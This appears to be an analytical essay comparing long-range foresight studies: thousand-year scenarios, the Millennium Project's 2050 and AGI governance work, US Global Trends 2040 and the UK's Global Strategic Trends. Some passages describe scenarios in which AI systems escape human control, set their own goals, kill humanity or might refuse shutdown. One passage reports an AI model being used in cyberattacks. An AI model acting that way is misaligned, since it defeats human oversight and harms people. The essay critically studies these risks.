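That conspiracy is the weakest part of the story. The robots share everything they know, and some of them are tiny surveillance devices, yet they fail to notice a plot against them for most of a century. Gordon asks whether machines smarter than the commandos would fall for it. He answers that the plan took a while but worked, through human ingenuity, randomness, secrecy, dedication and distraction. Without the assumption that the robots miss the plot, the scenario would end with people permanently subordinate to machines, so its happy ending is little evidence about whether people can regain control once they lose it.

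The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose online library republished the scenarios in 2002, praised them but thought their dates were far too late, because he expects technological progress to accelerate. Events support him on at least one point. Gordon does not mention machines that understand ordinary language until his account of the years around 2200, but such systems were in wide use by the early 2020s. Earlier dates would not change the causes of events in the story, but they would give people less time to react.

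### AI in the other five scenarios

Two more of the six scenarios contain machines that nobody controls. In "End of Humanity and the Rise of Phoenix", nuclear terrorism, engineered poisons and runaway nanotechnology wreck civilisation. Survivors build artificial life forms to run energy, food, water and telecommunications. Humanity dies out by the twenty-fourth century, mainly from disease, although Glenn adds that the artificial life forms "may well have decided" people were a threat and killed the last of them. The machines survive and prepare to leave the solar system.

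"The Great Divides" is a gentler version, in which humanity splits into "standard humans", who reject much new technology, and "con-techs", who merge with it. The con-techs create artificial life forms, one of which hunts down biological and nanotechnological agents left behind by terrorists. These life forms multiply into a variety no human can comprehend. They are beyond human control, but people believe they help keep the peace between the two groups.

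In "Still Alive at 3000", AI continues to support humanity. People keep adding rules to every system so that it takes account of wisdom and global ethics, though Glenn does not explain how anyone would know that the rules worked. Artificial life forms maintain much of the infrastructure for 10 billion people on Earth and 50 billion in space, which makes them agents with delegated authority. "It's About Time", a lecture on the history of time travel, briefly mentions "intellectual machines" as a product of quantum chips, and they remain tools. "ETI Disappoints after 9 Centuries" is about a fruitless search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It mentions small robots and vastly greater computing capacity, but AI plays no part in the outcome.

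In every scenario where machines escape human control, people first built them for a practical job, such as running utilities or cleaning up weapons. No scenario has a laboratory suddenly produce a superior intelligence. The danger in these scenarios comes from dependence that builds up over generations. This may reflect the thousand-year horizon as much as any belief about AI, because a sudden takeover in 2040 would have left little human history to describe.

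### Judging scenarios that nobody can check

Inayatullah (2012), in *Humanity 3000*, compared methods for looking 500 to 1,000 years ahead, drawing on a report he had written for the Foundation for the Future. He concluded that such work is likely to be more insightful and valid if it combines several methods and looks as far back as it looks forward. He also recommended setting projections in macrohistory, the study of large patterns in the rise and change of civilisations, and paying most attention to ruptures in how people know the world.

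The last recommendation draws on an argument in *Epistemes and the Long Term Future* (Inayatullah, 2002). Forecasters often assume that the framework of knowledge they work within will stay stable, although it shapes the forecast itself. For example, a learned European in the year 1000 listing the factors that would matter most in 2000 would probably have started with the Last Judgement, and could not have listed genetics. A list from 1999 may have similar gaps, and agreement among the panellists would not reveal them.

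Inayatullah brought Indian and feminist perspectives into his comparison, but he conceded that his approach stayed within Western frameworks of knowledge. The Project's six scenarios have the same limit. A professor in the year 3000 quotes the American astronomer Carl Sagan, people who refuse enhancement resemble the Amish, and the revolt against the robots is a "second crusade". Glenn writes that Indo-Chinese cultures dominate contemporary style in one of his futures, but he says almost nothing about how people in those cultures would view machines or minds.

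The Project said the purpose of the exercise was to draw attention to present factors that might affect humanity's long-term survival. It did not claim to describe the real year 3000, and it left open whether the process would broaden any futurist's thinking.

A stronger defence is that a scenario describes a mechanism people can examine long before the final date. The Robot Empire depends on owners accepting networked machines because each owner gains, even though the network as a whole weakens human control. Economists and engineers can study that incentive now. Thousand-year scenarios can also inform present decisions. Those of Haqq-Misra and colleagues, for instance, suggest what signs of technology astronomers might look for around other stars.

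A good novel does the same, but a panel should also show how widely experts share an idea. The ratings do this for the 19 factors. The stories, however, do not show which events came from panellists and which from Gordon or Glenn, so a reader cannot tell whether many experts expected anything like a Robot Empire. The added detail also makes the stories more vivid but, as with RAND's combined pictures of the future, less likely to come true as told.

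### How the Project built its scenarios for 2050

Work/Technology 2050 examined how new technology would affect jobs, and its horizon is close enough that some of its results can already be tested. The Millennium Project's *STEM Education Is Not Enough to Address the Future of Work* reports that the Project first reviewed more than 30 studies of the future of work to find questions they had neglected or answered badly. The Project then put these questions to experts in a Real-Time Delphi.

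Daheim and Wintermann, in *2050*, analysed the answers of the 298 experts who took part. Of these, 37% came from Europe and 33% from North America, although most of the world's workers live elsewhere, and men outnumbered women by four to one. The first question asked what percentage of the world could be unemployed in each of four years if social, political and economic systems stayed the same while technology and globalisation continued to advance. Extrapolations' *Unemployment Rates to 2050* puts the number of answers to this question at 279. The average estimates were:

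| Year | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of world unemployment | 11% | 16% | 20% | 24% |

These are averages, not medians, so a few extreme answers could pull them upwards. Some respondents expected 50% or even "nearly total unemployment" by 2050. The average for 2050 was 21% among European respondents and 26% among North Americans, and 27% among experienced forecasters compared with 21% among less experienced ones. For 2020, respondents with more expertise in AI and technology expected 14%. Daheim and Wintermann concluded that the more people knew about forecasting and technology, the more unemployment they expected.

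The technology specialists' extra knowledge did not help them forecast 2020, the only forecast year that has passed. Official estimates put world unemployment between 6% and 7% that year, during a pandemic, and at about 5% in 2025. The panel's average for 2020 was well above the official figure, and the specialists were further off than everyone else. The error is partly excused by the wording of the question, which asked what "could" happen under stated conditions. But those conditions roughly held in the few years before 2020, and technological unemployment did not appear on the scale the panel described.

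The Project then drafted three scenarios and collected comments on them through three more Real-Time Delphis. It is unclear how many people reviewed the scenarios, because *Work/Technology 2050* (2019), The Millennium Project's draft of the final report, gives the figure of over 450 participants once for the scenario reviewers and once for all nine of the study's surveys.

National workshops used the revised scenarios to propose strategies. There were eventually 30 workshops in 20 countries, according to Erwin, and the Project distilled their proposals into 93 actions. Five further panels, one each for government, business and labour, education, culture, and science and technology, rated these actions for effectiveness and feasibility and suggested another 118. Highly rated proposals included an independent government agency for forecasting technology, lifelong learning based on forecasts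 of the skills people will need, and international rules on liability for technological hazards. None of the 25 actions that the draft report lists as most effective deals specifically with keeping AGI under human control, although AI disasters occur in two of the three scenarios the workshops discussed.

### Three worlds with the same technology

The Millennium Project's *Future Work/Technology 2050 Global Scenarios* (2018) defines AGI as a general ability to learn, reason and adapt to many conditions for many purposes, and adds that AGI rewrites its own code to become smarter. It describes artificial superintelligence as a further stage, something like a new species with abilities beyond ours. Its three scenarios each divide a world workforce of 6 billion differently.

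| | It's Complicated | Political/Economic Turmoil | If Humans Were Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 2030s | 2030s | Mid-2030s |
| Control of AGI | People at first, but some systems set their own goals by 2040 | Nobody has reliable control | Developers cooperate on a safe start, and AGI becomes a commons without an owner |
| Employed | 1 in 3 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 |
| Self-employed | 1 in 3 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 |
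| Informal economy | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 6 |
| Unemployed or in transition | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 6 |
| Basic income | Affordable in many countries from the mid-2030s | Not in place | Widespread from the mid-2030s |

In "It's Complicated", computer-game characters with advanced AI develop their own goals and cause a few disasters. Volunteer hackers, sometimes working with governments, bring them under control. AI therefore mostly acts on delegated authority and occasionally acts independently.

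In "Political/Economic Turmoil", every safeguard fails. So many developers work so fast that few systems have an off-switch. Criminals use AI to steal money and fix elections, and autonomous weapons massacre unemployed demonstrators in six cities. By 2050 machines design better machines without human involvement, a global cyber command has failed to stop them, and some people worship superintelligences as gods.

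In "If Humans Were Free", campaigners fail to stop AGI research but frighten developers into working together on its safety. The resulting superintelligence cooperates with people, who depend on it without fully understanding it. A basic income pays for necessities and is funded by nine sources, including the closing of tax havens (20%), value-added tax (12%) and taxes on robots (11%). Most people work for themselves at whatever interests them. In this scenario, as in "It's Complicated", the US Supreme Court rules that any AI mature enough to demand rights automatically gets them. The Project does not say whether those rights would include refusing to be switched off, though human control might well depend on that.

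In 2050, about 17% of people are without work in two of these scenarios and 33% in the third, with the survey average of 24% in between. The scenarios vary less on AI than the experts did. One respondent in the first survey thought self-learning AI would "change everything" but did not expect it before 2050, and others expected it near the end of the period or later. But all three scenarios have AGI in the 2030s, and they differ in how well governments and developers prepare. This suits policy workshops, but participants had no scenario in which AGI comes much earlier or never.

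### The scenarios' 2020s and the real ones

The Project wrote these scenarios in the late 2010s and filled them with statements about the following decade. Several are specific enough to check.

| Scenario | Statement | What happened by 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It's Complicated | A devastating world recession in 2021 | The pandemic recession came in 2020, and the world economy grew strongly in 2021 |
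| It's Complicated | Narrow AI becomes widespread around 2025 | Broadly right, though the systems that spread fastest were general-purpose |
| It's Complicated | More than 250,000 collaborative robots by 2025 | Plausible, since annual sales exceeded 50,000 from 2022 |
| It's Complicated | Finland and Switzerland merge their welfare systems into a basic income | Neither did. Swiss voters had rejected the idea in 2016, and Finland's trial ended in 2018 |
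| Political/Economic Turmoil | Average world unemployment passes 15–20% in the early 2020s | It stayed below 7% |
| If Humans Were Free | About 345 million Americans in 2025, when $20,000 a year for each would cost about as much as the federal budget | Close: about 342 million people and a budget of about $7 trillion |
| If Humans Were Free | By the mid-2020s, fear of superintelligence creates one movement to stop AGI research and another to make AGI safe | Largely right |

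The statements about population and public spending were the most accurate, and official projections for both were available when the Project wrote. The forecasts of economic shocks were the least accurate. The forecast of a movement against AGI was good. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with dangers from advanced technology, asked laboratories in an open letter to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months. In 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The Institute already existed in 2018, and the scenario mentions it, though as a funder of safety research.

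The Project was wrong about the route to capable AI. In its scenarios, American, European and Chinese projects to study the brain compete in a "Great Brain Race" and lay the foundations for AGI, much as brain mapping had given rise to the robots in Gordon's empire 18 years earlier. The breakthroughs of the 2020s came from large neural networks trained mainly on text, which owed little to brain maps, and Europe's Human Brain Project ended in 2023. The scenarios list Google, IBM, Facebook, Baidu and SAP among the companies in the race but omit OpenAI, founded in 2015.

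A wrong date in one scenario does not refute the set, but all three include AGI in the 2030s, so this amounts to a forecast whether or not the Project intended one. It is too early to judge that forecast, and AGI may arrive sooner. The general-purpose models of 2026 arguably already meet the first part of the Project's definition, the ability to learn, reason and adapt for many purposes, though people still direct much of the work of improving them.

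### From the future of work to the control of AGI

The Project has since made AGI its main subject. Its *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (2023) warned that advanced AI could emerge sooner than expected and announced the first phase of a new study, in which 55 AI experts answered 22 questions about the issues AGI raises. In the second phase, 335 people from 65 countries took part in a Real-Time Delphi on possible rules for AGI and five models of international governance. The Project's *Future AI* (2026) puts the number of rules at 41.

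For the third phase, Glenn, AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and futurists Mariana Todorova, David Wood and José Cordeiro wrote scenarios to 2035 that range from failure to success. The Project released the combined report in August 2026 and said that people may confront several AIs more capable than themselves "within the next few years". The new scenarios end at about the time AGI first appears in "If Humans Were Free".

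The Millennium Project's view of regulation has also shifted. In that scenario, voluntary cooperation among developers works well enough to avoid government and international rules, which would have been too slow. The 2026 release treats such rules as necessary, and *Work Must Begin Today on Forging International Agreements on Global Governance* (Glenn, 2026) calls for countries to start negotiating now.

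The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* reports that the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a body of former Assembly presidents, asked Glenn to form and chair an expert panel on AGI. The panel's members, who served in a personal capacity, included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

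The programme's interviews, scenarios and panel agree partly because they share members. Their warnings may be right, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent groups. Russell was also among the 55 experts of the first phase, and Todorova sat on the panel and wrote one of the scenarios. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which helped to fund the first phase.

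## The US intelligence reports on global trends, 1997 to 2025

Between 1997 and 2021, the US National Intelligence Council published seven reports called Global Trends, each looking roughly 15 to 20 years ahead. The Council does long-range analysis for the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the country's 18 intelligence agencies. *Global Trends 2040* (2021), the last edition, describes the series in its foreword as a framework for policymakers drawing up a national security strategy early in an administration.

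A new edition therefore appeared about every four years. The University of Denver's *U.S. National Intelligence Council’s quadrennial Global Trends reports*, a short page on the university's forecasting work for four of the editions, describes the reports as documents for the incoming or re-elected president. Unlike the Millennium Project, the Council knew its main reader. It also released the reports to the public, warning that they gave its own view and not the agreed position of the intelligence agencies or US policy.

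### From structural forces to five scenarios

The National Intelligence Council's Strategic Futures Group wrote the 2021 edition after about three years of research. The acknowledgements list well over a hundred people and organisations. John Ikenberry, a Princeton scholar of international relations, co-led workshops throughout the project. The State Department's intelligence bureau hosted dozens of exchanges with outside experts, and contractors ran simulations and scenario exercises. Seventeen regional specialists wrote outlooks for five and twenty years ahead. The group also spoke to high school students in Washington, civil society groups in Africa and foresight units in other governments, including the British defence ministry's, which has its own scenario series.

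Most of the named scholars study politics, economics or international relations. A few knew AI well, including Jason Matheny, who had run the intelligence agencies' research arm and commented on early drafts, and James Manyika, then chairman of the McKinsey Global Institute. The Council did not publish a tally of its contributors' views, which a Delphi study would include, so readers cannot tell how far the contributors agreed about AI or other subjects.

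The analysis has three stages. The first covers four "structural forces": demographics, environment, economics and technology. The Council chose these partly because it thought the data allowed reasonably confident projections. The second covers "emerging dynamics", meaning how societies, states and the international system might respond to these forces. The Council considered this part less certain because it depends on human choices.

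For the third stage, the National Intelligence Council's *Scenarios for 2040* starts from three questions: how severe global challenges will become, how states and other actors will engage with the world, and what states will prioritize. The answers lead to five scenarios. In three of them, problems worsen gradually and the rivalry between the United States and China dominates. In the other two, a severe shock breaks the existing order. Just two possible answers to each question would give eight combinations, but the Council does not explain how it arrived at these five or which others it rejected.

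None of the three questions concerns technology. The Council had classed technology as a structural force, one that analysts can project with confidence, so its method did not require the scenarios to differ in how far AI advances. Technology fits poorly in that class, because the Council's own technology chapter begins by warning that timelines are uncertain and that the path from basic science to a transformative application is hard to see.

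### The technology chapter

The National Intelligence Council defines AI as cognition and creative problem solving by machines. It distinguishes narrow AI, which solves specific problems, from AGI, a possible future system that matches or exceeds a human's ability to understand and learn. A chart running from 1970 to 2060 shows six examples of narrow AI, from airplane autopilots and antilock brakes to facial recognition and autonomous vehicles, under the label "perform one specific task". The same chart includes AGI, with the note that its "emergence and capability are unclear". The Council gives AGI no date or probability and does not discuss how it would affect the world.

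The report is confident that narrow AI will benefit almost every aspect of life by 2040, including healthcare, transport, education, everyday software and crop yields. Countries that can afford to develop and adopt AI early, and organisations that already collect large amounts of data, will have a disproportionate advantage. Technology companies may have more resources and influence than some states.

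The National Intelligence Council discusses jobs in the most detail, partly in the economics chapter. There it cites studies suggesting that automation could eliminate 9% of existing jobs within 15 to 20 years and radically change about a third. It expects new technologies to create more jobs than they destroy, "judging from past episodes", but adds that jobs may disappear faster than new ones arrive. In a box headed "Could 2040 be jobless?", it notes that some economists think rapidly improving machines could cause more persistent job losses. The Council says automation had so far replaced mostly middle-skill workers, such as machine operators and office clerks, and might increasingly affect doctors, lawyers, engineers and university staff.

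The Council also connects automation to ageing. South Korea, for example, would lose 23% of its working-age population in two decades if the retirement age did not change, giving its companies a strong reason to use automation to replace or assist workers. Countries with growing workforces would probably see more displacement and more pressure on wages at the same level of automation. The Council also cites one study in which AI adds 1.2% a year to world GDP if 70% of companies adopt some form of it by 2030. Over ten years, that would make the world economy about 13% larger than otherwise.

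The passages on surveillance are more pessimistic. Cameras and other sensors, combined with AI, will monitor people and vehicles in cities around the world. Privacy and anonymity "may effectively disappear", whether people give them up or governments take them away. Authoritarian governments are likely to use the data to monitor and even control their populations. Synthetic media could distort the truth faster and on a larger scale than existing disinformation. The Council also expects some kinds of crime to become rarer when cameras can identify the criminal.

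On weapons, the Council expects AI to give strong advantages to countries that build it into their armed forces, and expects their opponents to develop ways of confusing it. Widespread military use would also raise the risk of unintended engagement or escalation.

In one short paragraph on *human control*, the Council says that the level of human involvement in AI decisions, "if any", will keep raising ethical concerns, and that the opacity of those decisions makes bias and unexpected outcomes more likely. It proposes international cooperation on transparent systems as a remedy. At the end of the chapter, it lists "runaway AI" as an existential risk, along with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. The Council calls such events improbable, hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, but recommends planning for them. It does not explain what runaway AI would be or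 how it might come about.

AI in this chapter is therefore mostly a tool. The remarks on weapons and on decisions made without human involvement come close to describing it as an agent with delegated authority, and only the phrase "runaway AI" describes it as an independent actor.

### AI in the five scenarios

The technology chapter contains the claim that AI will transform almost all industries. Three of the five scenarios do not mention AI at all.

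| Scenario | The world in 2040 | What AI does | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance of Democracies | The United States and its allies lead a democratic revival | Helps to drive an economic boom | Tool |
| A World Adrift | The West stagnates, and China gains influence without leading the world | Nothing | Absent |
| Competitive Coexistence | The United States and China trade heavily but remain rivals | Nothing | Absent |
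| Separate Silos | Globalisation collapses into self-sufficient blocs | Helps to keep the blocs economically viable | Tool |
| Tragedy and Mobilization | Famine leads the EU, China and activists to reform the world economy | Nothing | Absent |

AI matters most in "Renaissance of Democracies". In this National Intelligence Council scenario, democracies coordinate their research on AI, biotechnology and other fields after the success of the Covid-19 vaccines. Ten years of breakthroughs raise productivity and tax revenue. Better public services restore trust, and new technologies quickly identify and debunk false information. By the mid-2030s, the United States and its allies lead the world in AI, while China and Russia have driven their best scientists abroad.

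In "Separate Silos", advances in AI, energy and additive manufacturing help some states cope with the loss of trade. The National Intelligence Council also writes that innovation "atrophies" in this world, because closed blocs cannot attract foreign talent. Both could be true if the advances came before the blocs closed, but the Council does not say which came first.

Technologies that might use AI appear in the background of the National Intelligence Council's other three scenarios. In "A World Adrift", technology "fails to provide solutions", and China helps other governments with domestic surveillance. In "Competitive Coexistence", the United States and China compete for technological dominance, and rich countries use biometric tracking to manage guest workers. In "Tragedy and Mobilization", companies and states invest in technology for food, climate and health, and China promotes new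 energy technologies.

AI is not the main source of disruption in any of the Council's five scenarios, and deleting every reference to it would barely change them. Even in the first, AI is listed alongside robotics, biotechnology and energy storage, and a boom in any of these would have led to the same events. No scenario includes mass unemployment caused by AI, a war that military AI starts by accident, or a system that people cannot control, although the technology and economics chapters raise all three possibilities. None of the five includes AGI, which the Millennium Project had put into all three of its own scenarios three years earlier.

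### The expectations and the position in 2026

The picture of AI as a collection of single-purpose systems became outdated fastest. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many kinds of written task, in June 2020, nine months before the Council published, but the technology chapter does not mention language models. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and in July 2025 general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By 2026, a single model could write software, translate, tutor and interpret images. The Council had expected some of these benefits, including personalised education and better everyday software, but it expected them "by 2040" and from separate applications.

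The 2021 chart's note that the arrival of AGI was unclear is still defensible in a narrow sense, because people still disagree about what would count as AGI. In 2026, however, they disagree about whether the best models already qualify, and the chart gave readers no reason to expect that question so soon.

The chapter is also wrong about where cyber risk would grow most. The Council expected networks to become more vulnerable because hundreds of billions of connected devices would give attackers more targets. It cited estimates of 64 billion devices by 2025, but industry counts for that year were nearer 20 billion. Meanwhile, attackers began delegating work to AI. In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, with people stepping in at only a few points.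 The Council had covered AI acting on delegated authority in one paragraph on ethics.

Several other expectations have proved largely accurate. Synthetic video and audio have become cheap and convincing. Competition between the United States and China over AI has intensified, and a few companies do most of the leading research. By 2024, Ukraine was using drones that could steer themselves to a target after jamming cut the link to the pilot, and both Ukraine and Russia have worked on countermeasures.

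The forecast about professional work was good for 2021, when many people still associated automation with factories and driving. Software development, translation and legal research are among the kinds of work language models have affected most. World unemployment remains low, which is consistent with the Council's view that new jobs will outnumber lost ones. But a 2025 Stanford analysis of American payroll records found employment falling among young workers in the most exposed occupations, the kind of early loss the Council thought possible. The Council also quoted a World Economic Forum estimate that automation would create 97 million jobs and displace 85 million by 2025. This estimate is almost impossible to check because no statistical office counts jobs by whether automation created them.

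The claims about privacy and authoritarian control have until 2040 to come true, and the evidence so far differs widely between countries.

### Undefended assumptions and missing numbers

Steven Aftergood, who wrote about government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, reviewed the report a week after it came out. He observed that "Renaissance of Democracies" rests on many assumptions, not all of which the Council had stated or defended. The central one is that open societies innovate better than closed ones. Aftergood thought this would be very convenient if it were always true, but gave Russian military robotics as a counterexample, because Russia had developed a wide range of new systems while suppressing dissent.

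He nevertheless found the scenario useful. If it depends on Chinese and Russian scientists moving to the United States, American immigration rules worked against it by making it hard for foreign AI specialists to stay after their studies. Comparing a hoped-for future with current policy can show what would have to change.

The Council partly answers this in its foreword, where it says the scenarios are meant to broaden readers' sense of what is possible, not to predict. One of the five, "A World Adrift", also makes the opposite assumption, that central direction and the repression of competing voices help China adapt better than the West, so the set as a whole does not imply that democracies must win. But the Council also promised to "show our work", and presenting two contrary assumptions does not tell a policymaker which has more evidence behind it. In January 2025, the Chinese company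 DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, that came close to the best American model then on sale. This does not refute the optimistic scenario, which is set in the mid-2030s, but it gives some support to Aftergood's doubt about the mechanism.

The other criticism is older and applies to the whole series. It comes from *Trending Upward* (2012), an article in the magazine *Foreign Policy* by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who had spent decades measuring the accuracy of political experts. They argued that the Council should express its forecasts as numerical probabilities. Forecasters have trouble learning from their mistakes when nobody can score their statements.

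Reviews of the Council's past reports illustrate the problem. For the 2021 edition, the National Intelligence Council re-examined earlier reports for lessons. It noted that they had foreseen new diseases and even imagined a pandemic, but had lacked a full picture of the disruption one could cause. Gregory Treverton, who chaired the Council in 2015, checked *Global Trends 2015*, published in 2000. In a commentary for the consultancy SMA, he judged that it had done "pretty well", though with too much straight-line projection. He may be right, but another reader could grade the same report differently, and neither could show how much better it did than a simple extrapolation.

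Since 2015, the intelligence agencies' analytic standards have assigned probability ranges to certain words, so that "likely" means a 55–80% chance and "almost certainly" means 95–99%. If the Council used the words in this sense, some of its forecasts have rough probabilities. For example, it wrote that new technologies are "likely" to create more jobs than they destroy by about 2040, which would imply a 20–45% chance that they will not. That is a large probability for such a serious outcome, yet none of the five scenarios centers on it. The omission would have been easier to notice if the Council had stated the probability.

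The standard does not cover words such as "may" and "could", which appear in many of the technology chapter's claims. The Council could have given probabilities for separate developments in the scenarios, such as Western leadership in AI by 2035, although each scenario is too detailed for a probability to suit it as a whole. It could also have added forecasts with earlier dates so that the next edition could report the results.

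### The 2025 edition and its suppression

The Strategic Futures Group had drafted the next edition when Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, abolished the group. She announced this to her staff on 20 August 2025 as part of wider cuts to her office. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* reported that the office had already shrunk from nearly 2,000 employees to about 1,500 since February and would shrink further to about 1,300. The National Intelligence Council itself remained in place.

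Gabbard's office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gave its reasons in a fact sheet: the group had neglected its purpose, and members of a "deep state" had used it to promote a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team had reviewed the draft and concluded that it broke professional standards of analysis to advance political aims contrary to "all of the current President's national security priorities". The fact sheet does not quote the draft or specify which standards it broke.

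Several former officials rejected the charge in comments to *The New York Times*, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, denied that the reports had ever pursued a political agenda, called the attack on their writers offensive, and warned that the country might be unprepared for threats such as climate change. Others said that the climate material had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels.

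Paul Pillar, a former intelligence officer who had served on the Council, argued more generally in The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* that hardly any other intelligence product was as detached from current policy debates as these reports. His reasons were that they look far ahead and identify problems without proposing solutions.

Pillar's description mostly fits the 2021 edition. One exception is the scenario "Tragedy and Mobilization", in which Green parties sweep elections and rescue a world that had ignored the environment. A sceptical reader could take that for a political preference. But the 2021 edition is little evidence about the unpublished draft. Gabbard's office made two accusations, and only the one about analytic standards concerns the quality of the work. An accurate report on long-run trends might well conflict with a president's priorities,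 and one reason to commission it is to warn him of such conflicts. Without the draft, outsiders cannot judge whether the analysis was poor.

The cancelled 2025 edition would have been the first since the release of ChatGPT. The series' last long-range public account of AI is therefore a chapter from March 2021.

Nothing official appears to have replaced it. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) still publishes an annual threat assessment, but the March 2026 edition concentrates on direct threats to the United States, mainly over the following year. Straight Arrow News points out that each report took months of work under the outgoing administration to be ready for the next, so a new president who wanted to revive the series would have to recruit a team and start again.

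Work from two Washington think tanks covers part of the gap. Former Council forecasters write the Stimson Center's *Top 10 Global Risks*, an annual list now in its ninth edition. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) surveys strategists and futurists about the next ten years, roughly half the horizon of *Global Trends 2040*, and discusses how AI could change both the future and people's ability to predict it.

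## The UK defence scenarios to 2055

Britain's counterpart to the American series, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends*, is still being published. The first edition came out in 2003, and the seventh (2024) looks ahead to 2055. Defence planners have a practical reason to look that far ahead, since a warship designed in the 2020s may still be at sea in the 2050s. Like the American reports, *Global Strategic Trends* states that its findings do not represent official policy.

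### How the Ministry made the study

The Futures Team of the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the Ministry of Defence's think tank, wrote the scenarios. The team combined British officers and civil servants with colleagues from Australia, Brazil, Finland, Germany and Sweden. Its meetings and visits covered 40 countries, and it worked with 47 academic institutions and drew on more than 60 research papers.

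The Ministry says the team consulted over 10,000 people, but its account of the method does not give their fields or how much they agreed. The Millennium Project surveyed 298 experts and published the averages, so readers can learn more about expert opinion from its smaller survey.

The researchers divided the world into nine regions and five "shared spaces": the Arctic, the Antarctic, the oceans, space and cyberspace. They looked for trends in each, compared them across subjects such as society and the economy, and asked specialists to test the logic and evidence. They also used surveys, statistical models and an AI-based literature review. They tried out large language models too, and always cross-checked the results.

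From this work, the UK Ministry of Defence drew six global drivers of change:

- rivalry between states and other groups for global power
- population growth, ageing and migration
- climate change and damage to the natural world
- new technology and closer digital links
- changes in how economies work and where they get their energy
- rising inequality and the strain it puts on governments

The team grouped 22 trends under the drivers. They plotted each trend by its uncertainty and likely impact on global security, and acknowledged that these ratings were subjective. A second chart links trends that have a medium or high influence on one another.

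The Ministry calls this second chart a cross-impact analysis. It can show a planner that inequality affects migration, but unlike cross-impact balance, it cannot show which combinations of developments would be mutually supporting, because each trend has only one direction. Inequality, for example, "will increase", and there is no alternative state in which it falls.

The UK Ministry of Defence assumes that predicting the future is impossible, yet all 22 of its trends contain the word "will". They are in effect forecasts, and most are too vague to score for accuracy. The Ministry's account of its method also doesn't define words such as "likely" and "may" as percentages.

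### AI in work, government and decisions

The eighth trend is that societies and economies "will become increasingly automated and artificial intelligence-dependent". The UK Ministry of Defence is therefore confident about the direction of change but does not commit to an amount. The statement would be true if automation rose slightly by 2055 or if it replaced nearly all human work.

On *work*, the technology chapter notes that AI has already extended automation from factories to call centres, payment processing and fraud detection. It predicts that machines will do much of the mechanical and mathematical work while people concentrate on creative and strategic decisions. That division was already doubtful in 2024, and the chapter itself describes AI that composes media.

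The Ministry warns that a rapid roll-out of automation may cause large-scale unemployment in some sectors, and instability if governments handle it badly. It does not estimate how many jobs are at risk. But East Asian countries may welcome automation to make up for shrinking workforces.

The UK Ministry of Defence expects technology to strengthen state power in some ways and weaken it in others. Governments will be able to use data to prepare for crises, deliver services and monitor their populations more closely. But companies will continue to lead the development of disruptive technologies, and may increasingly set the rules for their use. The Ministry lists this kind of tension, in which states gain new roles while losing some of their abilities, as one of five "core contradictions", and does not predict which side will prevail.

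The Ministry expects machines to take on more advanced roles in *decision-making*, until people regard them more as partners than as tools. It thinks this will work only if people and machines can anticipate each other's decisions.

It illustrates the danger with two biased systems. During the Covid-19 pandemic, software that sorted chest X-rays rated patients scanned lying down as more seriously ill, because the severe cases in its training data had been scanned that way. Amazon abandoned a recruitment program that had learned a bias against women from ten years of the company's hiring. Both systems reproduced a pattern in their data, and people could discard them once they noticed it, so the examples are of little help in understanding systems that would be hard to stop.

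The chapter's section on AI does not mention AGI or loss of control. It comes closest in discussing AI that writes its own code or develops itself, which the Ministry calls "not an implausible development" in the longer term. The first consequence it suggests is a revolution in computer games. It does not consider what a self-improving system might pursue or whether anyone could halt it. By 2026, programmers were routinely using language models to write code, and AI companies were using them to help build their successors, so part of this prospect had arrived within two years.

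The Ministry writes that by 2055 language software may be helping to break down barriers between societies. This date looks even more cautious, because free translation services had been doing this for years before 2024.

The Ministry expresses more concern about AI in a short closing chapter on how the world might go better. It warns that unrestricted competition in AI could create new risks with far-reaching global consequences, but does not specify the risks. It also suggests that rival powers could build trust by cooperating on safety.

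### Autonomous weapons

The Ministry argues that many rich countries will have fewer young people to recruit, so military automation could become a necessity for some governments and a source of advantage for others. It then uses American and Chinese research budgets for 2023 as a guide to what armed forces will have by 2055.

| Function | What the Ministry expects by 2055 | Where a person decides |
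|---|---|---|
| Attack | More drones, both advanced and mass-produced, and more autonomous systems in general | Not specified |
| Surveillance | Wide-ranging sensors, with AI analysis available to many more users | Not specified |
| Command | AI and quantum technologies that improve control and decisions | Implied, since the technology supports commanders |
| Joint operations | Teams of people and machines | Shared, with no fixed division of tasks |

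The chapter on conflict treats it as each government's choice whether to reserve any decision for a person, including the decision to kill. Governments will weigh the relative cost of machines and people, the public's tolerance of casualties, and legal and ethical objections. They will choose differently, and the Ministry thinks these differences could alter the balance of military power.

Britain had already made part of this choice in 2022, when the Ministry's policy on AI in defence rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Such a rule is hard to apply without a working definition of autonomous weapons, which a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt in 2023. The study did not have to repeat current policy, but it could usefully have examined whether the policy would survive a war against an opponent with no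 such rule.

That depends largely on speed. The chapter discusses how fast countries can replace lost equipment, which the war in Ukraine has shown to be important, but not what happens when machines act faster than people can supervise them.

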